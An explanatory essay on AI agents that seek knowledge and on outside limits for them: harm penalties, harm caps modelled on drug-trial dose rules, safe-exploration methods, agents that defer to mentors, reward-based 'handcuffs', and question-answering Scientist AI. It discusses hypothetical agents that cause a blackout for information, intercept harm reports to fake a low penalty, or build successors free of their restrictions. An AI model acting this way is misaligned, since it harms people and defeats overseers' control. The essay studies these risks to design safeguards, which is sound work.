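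Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to seek information mostly by calculating its value, meaning how much better the AI expects to do at its goals if it finds something out first. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligence, they argue that a machine can learn this way without enjoying discovery, though people often assume it would never bother to learn otherwise.

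Suppose a repair program can replace only one part of the rattling pump. It earns 10 points for replacing the broken part and nothing for replacing the other, so it expects 5 points if it guesses. Listening first raises this to 9 and opening the pump raises it to 10, so the tests add 4 and 5 points. If opening the pump also loses 2 points of production, that test adds only 3 points, and the program listens instead. KL-KSA would still open the pump, because that gives 1 bit of information and listening gives only 0.53.

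The two agents differ far more on questions that have no bearing on the repair. Learning which district would be last to regain power after a blackout is worth 3 bits to KL-KSA but nothing to the repair program, which would therefore leave the grid alone. Even so, the repair program is not inherently safe. If the answer were worth 6 points to it, and nothing in its score represented the people without power, it would have as little reason as KL-KSA to avoid causing a blackout.

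Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculation could lead a machine to investigate something that merely looks odd, such as a discolored patch of soil that turns out to hide treasure, without any feeling of curiosity. The machine could notice how often odd things have proved useful and set aside some effort for investigating them. They add that it could adjust that effort much faster than evolution adjusted human instincts, which they doubt are close to the best possible.

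They give the example of such a machine that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake. It might spend its first million years using up a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then use the remaining galaxies to make the best one forever. KL-KSA stops exploring only when it has nothing left to learn. The cheesecake machine would stop once a better cheesecake was no longer worth the search, but its experiments could still use up a galaxy.

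Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine with other goals would not decide to become curious for its own sake. A machine that wants as many titanium cubes as possible would foresee that a new love of discovery would take resources away from cubes, so it would leave itself as it is. They add that even an AI that starts out with a basic drive to explore might replace it with the more efficient calculation.

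That last step depends on why the machine explores. If exploring is only a habit that helps it reach other goals, it loses nothing by changing to a better method. If it wants knowledge for its own sake, the reasoning about titanium cubes applies in reverse, since the machine would foresee learning less if it gave up that goal. KL-KSA wants knowledge for its own sake, so it would have no reason to turn into anything else. The argument therefore makes such an agent less likely to arise from another kind, but no more likely to disappear once it exists.

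Yudkowsky and Soares consider their prediction the most likely outcome, but not a certain one. They accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that a machine rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts about what to investigate. Such a machine would probably have many other goals competing with its curiosity, so it would differ from KL-KSA, which seeks only information.

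A pure knowledge-seeker is more likely to come about because somebody builds one. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a program that keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds. It receives no outside reward and chooses its actions entirely by internal signals, such as how badly its hypotheses predicted the last result. They present it as an example to build on, though people still specify the range of hypotheses it can consider. Such a goal does little harm while the program has nothing to break.

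## What limits can be added from outside?

Anyone who gives a knowledge-seeking agent real equipment will want more protection than the agent's own objective provides. They can penalize or cap harm, leave the exploring to a trusted mentor, or build a system that only answers questions. Each option reduces learning somewhat and still leaves some danger.

### A price on damage

The smallest change is to subtract harm from the agent's reward. At step $k$ it would then receive

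$$IG(o_k)-\lambda\,h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the harm it does at that step, in whatever unit the designer chooses. The factor $\lambda$ (lambda) is an exchange rate, the number of bits that one unit of harm costs the agent.

Suppose the blackout that yields 3 bits would leave 100,000 homes without power for five hours, or 500,000 home-hours. A penalty of 0.00001 bits per home-hour would subtract 5 bits, so the agent would leave the grid alone. At half that rate the penalty would be 2.5 bits, and the agent would cause the blackout. The designer has to set the rate before knowing which experiments the agent will think of, with no market rate to copy, because nobody trades bits for home-hours.

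In the example of the tank and its heater, the amount of heat the agent adds depends heavily on the penalty the designer sets. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per unit of heat, the agent does best to add about 14 units, and it learns 3.85 bits. If the penalty is 0.01 bits per unit, it does best to add about 144 units, and it learns 7.17 bits. A designer who sets the penalty ten times too low therefore gets about ten times the heat, while the agent learns only 3.3 bits more. At a penalty of 1 bit per unit, the agent never turns the heater on.

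A large enough penalty for each death can stop an agent from running experiments that are certain to kill someone, but no finite penalty rules out every experiment that might. An agent that starts with 3,000 bits of uncertainty can't expect to learn more than 3,000 bits in total, so if the penalty is higher than that, it has no reason to run an experiment that is sure to kill. But at 3,000 bits per death, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone subtracts only 3 bits, and the agent accepts that risk for an experiment that yields 3.1. Raising the penalty to a million bits makes dangerous experiments rarer, since the agent would then accept a risk of only about 3 in a million for the same 3.1 bits.

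A harm term also gives the agent something to fake. Orseau's argument that KL-KSA cannot fake knowledge does not apply to harm. If the penalty depends on hospital reports, the agent can reduce the penalty by intercepting them. To prevent this, the designer would have to base the penalty on what the agent believes has happened, which requires a definition of harm that fits every hypothesis the agent considers. Such a definition is feasible for some harms, such as homes losing power, but much harder for others, such as cruelty.

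### A ceiling, as in drug trials

With a ceiling on harm, the agent chooses the most informative experiment whose harm stays below a limit. The designer no longer has to decide how much harm a given amount of information justifies, but somebody must be able to measure the harm and forecast it before the experiment. A ceiling can't prevent harm that the agent discovers only by running the experiment. Plant-friendly identification uses this kind of ceiling, with limits that engineers know in advance.

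Doctors face this problem when they first test a cancer drug in people. They want to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and can't do so without approaching doses that are too toxic. Before the trial they define which side effects count as severe, and they usually start at a dose that animal tests suggest is safe. In the traditional "3+3" design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three receive the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the doctors go higher only if none of those three has a severe side effect. In every other case they stop raising the dose.

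The doctors go on to a higher dose about 91% of the time if the current one causes severe side effects in 10% of patients, 49% of the time if it does so in 30%, and 17% of the time if it does so in 50%. The rule limits how many people suffer an overdose before the doctors reconsider, but it doesn't prevent overdoses.

Newer designs update a set of hypotheses by Bayes' rule and directly cap the chance of an overdose. Typically, no patient may receive a dose with more than a 25% chance of exceeding the highest tolerable one. Suppose a drug comes in six doses, each equally likely to be the highest tolerable one. A patient has a 10% chance of a severe side effect at any tolerable dose and a 50% chance at any higher dose.

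| First patient receives | Chance of an overdose | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dose 1 | 0% | 0 bits |
| Dose 2 | 17% | 0.093 bits |
| Dose 3 | 33% | 0.138 bits |
| Dose 4 | 50% | 0.147 bits |

KL-KSA, looking one step ahead, would start with dose 4. Doses 5 and 6 are riskier and yield less information. The cap permits at most dose 2, so the first patient yields a little over a third less information than on dose 4. If the first two patients on dose 2 have no severe side effects, the chance that dose 3 is too high falls from 33% to just under 25%, so the third patient may receive it under the same cap.

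The cap can also prevent doctors from learning an answer. Suppose they know that doses 1 to 5 are tolerable and consider dose 6 equally likely to be tolerable or not. Giving anyone dose 6 would carry a 50% chance of an overdose, which the cap forbids, and the doctors can learn nothing more from the lower doses. They therefore never learn the last bit, whether dose 6 is tolerable. Without the cap, KL-KSA would give somebody dose 6.

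Doctors accept a limit as high as 25% partly because the patients are seriously ill, have agreed to take part, and might suffer from a dose too weak to help. None of these reasons applies to an experiment that only satisfies an agent's curiosity, so its limit would have to be much lower, and the agent would learn less.

### Exploring inside a safe set

Programs can apply the same principle to actions with unknown effects. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives a program a known cost function, which penalizes events such as collisions, and a limit on the expected cost of each episode, an attempt of fixed length. The program doesn't know how its surroundings respond to its actions, so it keeps every model that is consistent with its data, within a margin of error. It counts a policy as safe only if the expected cost stays within the limit under the worst of those models. It then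 follows the safe policy that should take it through the situations it is least able to predict. What it learns narrows the range of models, which usually shows that more policies are safe.

This pessimism would change the decision about venting the tank, where KL-KSA accepted a 0.001 chance of destroying the building. A learner that judges actions by the worst plausible model would refuse to vent it as long as any plausible hypothesis predicted the explosion.

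As and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer sets in advance, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that after a finite number of episodes the program has learned enough to find a policy nearly as good as the best one it can safely reach. They assume that the surroundings respond smoothly, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the program starts with at least one policy already known to be safe. They call the safe starting policy crucial because nobody can ensure safety without prior knowledge of the system.

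The guarantee covers only expected cost, and a policy that causes no collisions nine times out of ten and ten collisions the tenth time has the same expected cost as one that always causes a single collision. If the guarantee holds with 99% probability, it can also leave out a danger that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real.

In tests on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version without the pessimism broke them, as did OPAX, an earlier program that explores without regard to safety. On the pendulum, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the range of possible movements well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the boundary. It then did somewhat worse at swinging the pendulum up because of its caution.

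As and colleagues also tested a simplified version that steered simulated robots using camera images. It broke the safety limits much less often than its rivals, but still broke them sometimes. The robots first practiced for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, with no penalty for unsafe behavior. That is reasonable in a simulator or a padded laboratory, but it means somebody has to provide a place where mistakes don't matter.

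*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) contains a related theorem about a learner that follows only policies that are safe under pessimistic assumptions, and collects data only where its uncertainty exceeds a chosen tolerance. The region it can show to be safe never shrinks. The learner stays safe throughout and learns the system's responses to within the tolerance wherever it can safely reach, but leaves the rest unexplored.

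If a designer lists blackouts as a harm, a program of this kind would not cause a blackout to see which district regains power last. Every plausible model predicts that opening the breakers cuts the power, so the limit rules out the experiment, up to the stated probability of error. It does not cover harms the designer forgot to list, and the agent gives no weight to any harm below the limit.

### Letting a mentor explore

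A designer who can't list every harm may still know someone who wouldn't cause any. Cohen and colleagues built their agent Mentee on this idea, after proving that agents guaranteed to do well in every environment end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, but when it needs to explore, it hands control to a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust.

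It decides when to ask by the same measure that drives KL-KSA. Mentee has beliefs about how its environment works and about how the mentor chooses actions, and it calculates how much it expects to learn about both by letting the mentor act for a while. At each step, the probability that it hands over control is

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\min\left(1,\;\eta\,V_{m,k}/m\right)$$

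Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor, and $\eta$ (eta) sets how readily it asks. Each fraction appears $m$ times in the sum, once for each $k$, and together they add up to 1, so $\beta$ cannot exceed 1. With $\eta=0.1$, a single step with the mentor that is expected to yield 2 bits raises the probability by 10 percentage points. The formula includes forecasts from earlier steps because some discoveries take many steps, and the mentor needs a fair chance of keeping control until they are made.

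Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, because it has only finitely many bits to gain. They also prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Both results assume that Mentee's discounting gives it a bounded effective horizon. They tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid in which about a fifth of the tiles were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps.

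Cohen and colleagues say that the guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. When Mentee pursues reward on its own, it may still generalize badly, with disastrous results.

Leaving exploration to a mentor would change KL-KSA more than it changes a reward-seeker. Mentee can seek reward between explorations, but everything KL-KSA does is exploration, so it would only watch the mentor. It would learn what the mentor's actions reveal, and would learn about the actions the mentor avoids only as far as the other evidence bears on them. This would be a loss, because KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it never takes partly by choosing its own evidence. In return, the mentor would decide whether anyone dissects the beetle or cuts the power.

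### Handcuffs made of reward

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to address the agent's behavior when it acts on its own, which Mentee leaves open. Their agent is a variant of AIXI. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses also allow for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number the designer chooses. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect, averaged over time, falls to −1 or below.

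Suppose it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever from now on. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the expected value is at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)\,p$$

With $L=999$, this reaches −1 when $p$ is 0.002. An agent used to good rewards has little to gain from a change and a lot to lose, so even a small suspicion makes it call the mentor.

The suspicion comes from new events. For any event that has never happened, there is a hypothesis that the world will go on exactly as before until it happens, and that every reward after that will be $-L$. No past observation can refute this. Asymptotically optimal agents pulled the lever again because of the opposite hypothesis, that the untried action led to maximal reward forever. The shorter the computer program needed to recognize the event, the more weight the agent's prior gives to this danger.

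The safety theorem makes this exact. Take any event $E$ that a program can always recognize from the history of actions and observations, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a constant $C$, the same for all events, such that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent's own reward-maximizing choices never bring about $E$ until one of the mentors has done so. The theorem assumes that the agent's prior covers every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. It does not assume that the mentors are good. If a mentor would open the breakers to see what happened, the theorem offers no protection once the mentor has done it.

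After that the protection wears off gradually. Suppose $L$ is a thousand times larger than the theorem requires. Then the agent's own choices can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences of the event, but they may cause the 37th. If mentors keep having the same accident, the agent may eventually cause it too.

The simplicity condition is the hard one to meet. A short program could probably detect that the agent has just sent the command that opens the breakers. Detecting that the agent is experimenting on somebody who has not agreed to it would take a longer program, because it would need to recognize people, experiments and consent. Every extra bit of program length doubles the $L$ that the theorem requires, so 100 extra bits, about a dozen characters of text, multiply it by roughly $10^{30}$.

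A larger $L$ makes the agent more cautious. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and never gives a negative reward, the expected number of steps on which low value triggers a handover is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$, where $w$ is the weight the agent first gave to the true environment. With $L=999$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w$ one in a million, this bound is about 1.4 million steps, and doubling $L$ doubles it. The agent also hands over at random, less and less often, to learn from the mentors. Under their schedule, with $\gamma=0.9$, these random handovers take up to about a third of the first million steps and about 5% of the first billion. In return, the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times.

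Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other weaknesses. No program can compute the agent exactly. The agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it won't achieve anything recognizably new that its mentors couldn't. The mentors have to act safely even when they take over in a situation the agent created. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions, and a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

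The handcuffs are also harder to apply to a knowledge-seeker, because they work on an agent that gets high reward for staying where it is. KL-KSA's reward shrinks as it learns, and the situations that would teach it most are often the new ones that the handcuffs discourage it from entering. The proof does not cover an agent whose reward is information. A designer who combined the handcuffs with KL-KSA would get either a very cautious knowledge-seeker that leaves most new experiments to its mentors or, with a smaller $L$, one that occasionally risks a new experiment itself.

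### Removing the actions

The third approach replaces the agent with a system that explains the world without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called a Scientist AI. Its world model produces theories of what causes what, each weighted by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories.

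The system therefore handles hypotheses much as KL-KSA does, but it doesn't use its beliefs to choose actions. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent as combining intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world, and argue that removing any one of the three avoids most of the risk of losing control. They remove the goals and restrict the means to stating probabilities. During training, the system is fitted to a fixed body of data and isn't rewarded for changing the world the data came from.

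Without experiments, though, it could not work out which of the two warning lamps drives the other, however much it calculated. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a generator that proposes experiments, with a higher probability for those with more expected information gain about the theories, the quantity KL-KSA also uses. People then run the experiments and add the results to the data. If the generator's probabilities were proportional to the gain and it had only three experiments to choose from, it would propose the 3-bit blackout 66% of the time, opening the pump 22% and listening to the pump 12%.

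As a second safeguard, another copy of the Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed experiment would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the experiment if that probability is too high. Suppose a rule forbids "serious harm", and it is unclear whether five hours without power counts. The safeguard would block the blackout as long as the stricter reading remained plausible. This handles vague rules better than a fixed cost function does, though it also blocks some experiments that people would have approved.

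An old objection to such systems, which Bengio and colleagues take seriously, is that answers change the world too, because people act on them. A system that wanted its predictions to be accurate over the long run might steer people toward a more predictable world, much as the agent that wanted predictable observations scrapped the workshop's machines. Even a system without such a goal might face a question with several self-fulfilling answers. If it announces that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it announces that the bank is sound, the bank survives. Either prediction would be correct, so the system would in effect be choosing whether the bank fails.

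The proposal combines several limits. The training objective has only one best answer to each question, which leaves the system no room to favor one outcome. The system should refuse questions with impossible premises, because any answer would fit them. Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which breaks the loop in the bank example, and a second copy can then judge whether releasing the answer would be harmful. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan across them.

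This deals reasonably well with a system that steers people by accident. Bengio and colleagues admit that they need more research on whether goals could emerge in some other way, and that the methods for finding theories had worked only on small, specialized problems at the time of writing. In practice, the network would also only approximate the single best answer, so a little room for choice would remain.

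The proposals, by contrast, are meant to influence what people do. If a refinery's operators were shown a list of experiments ranked by information, many of the tests near the top would be ones they had always avoided. The screening would remove some, and the operators would decide on the rest with a better forecast of the harm than people usually have. Researchers who want an answer badly enough may still run destructive experiments. The main drawback for learning is delay, since discovery can go no faster than people approve and carry out experiments.

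That delay is also a reason to remove people from the process. Bengio and colleagues warn that users could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, carrying out its answers automatically and feeding back the results. They want both screening and laws to prevent this, because they don't think technical measures alone are enough. A laboratory that connected the generator to its robots and removed the screening would have built something close to a knowledge-seeking agent.
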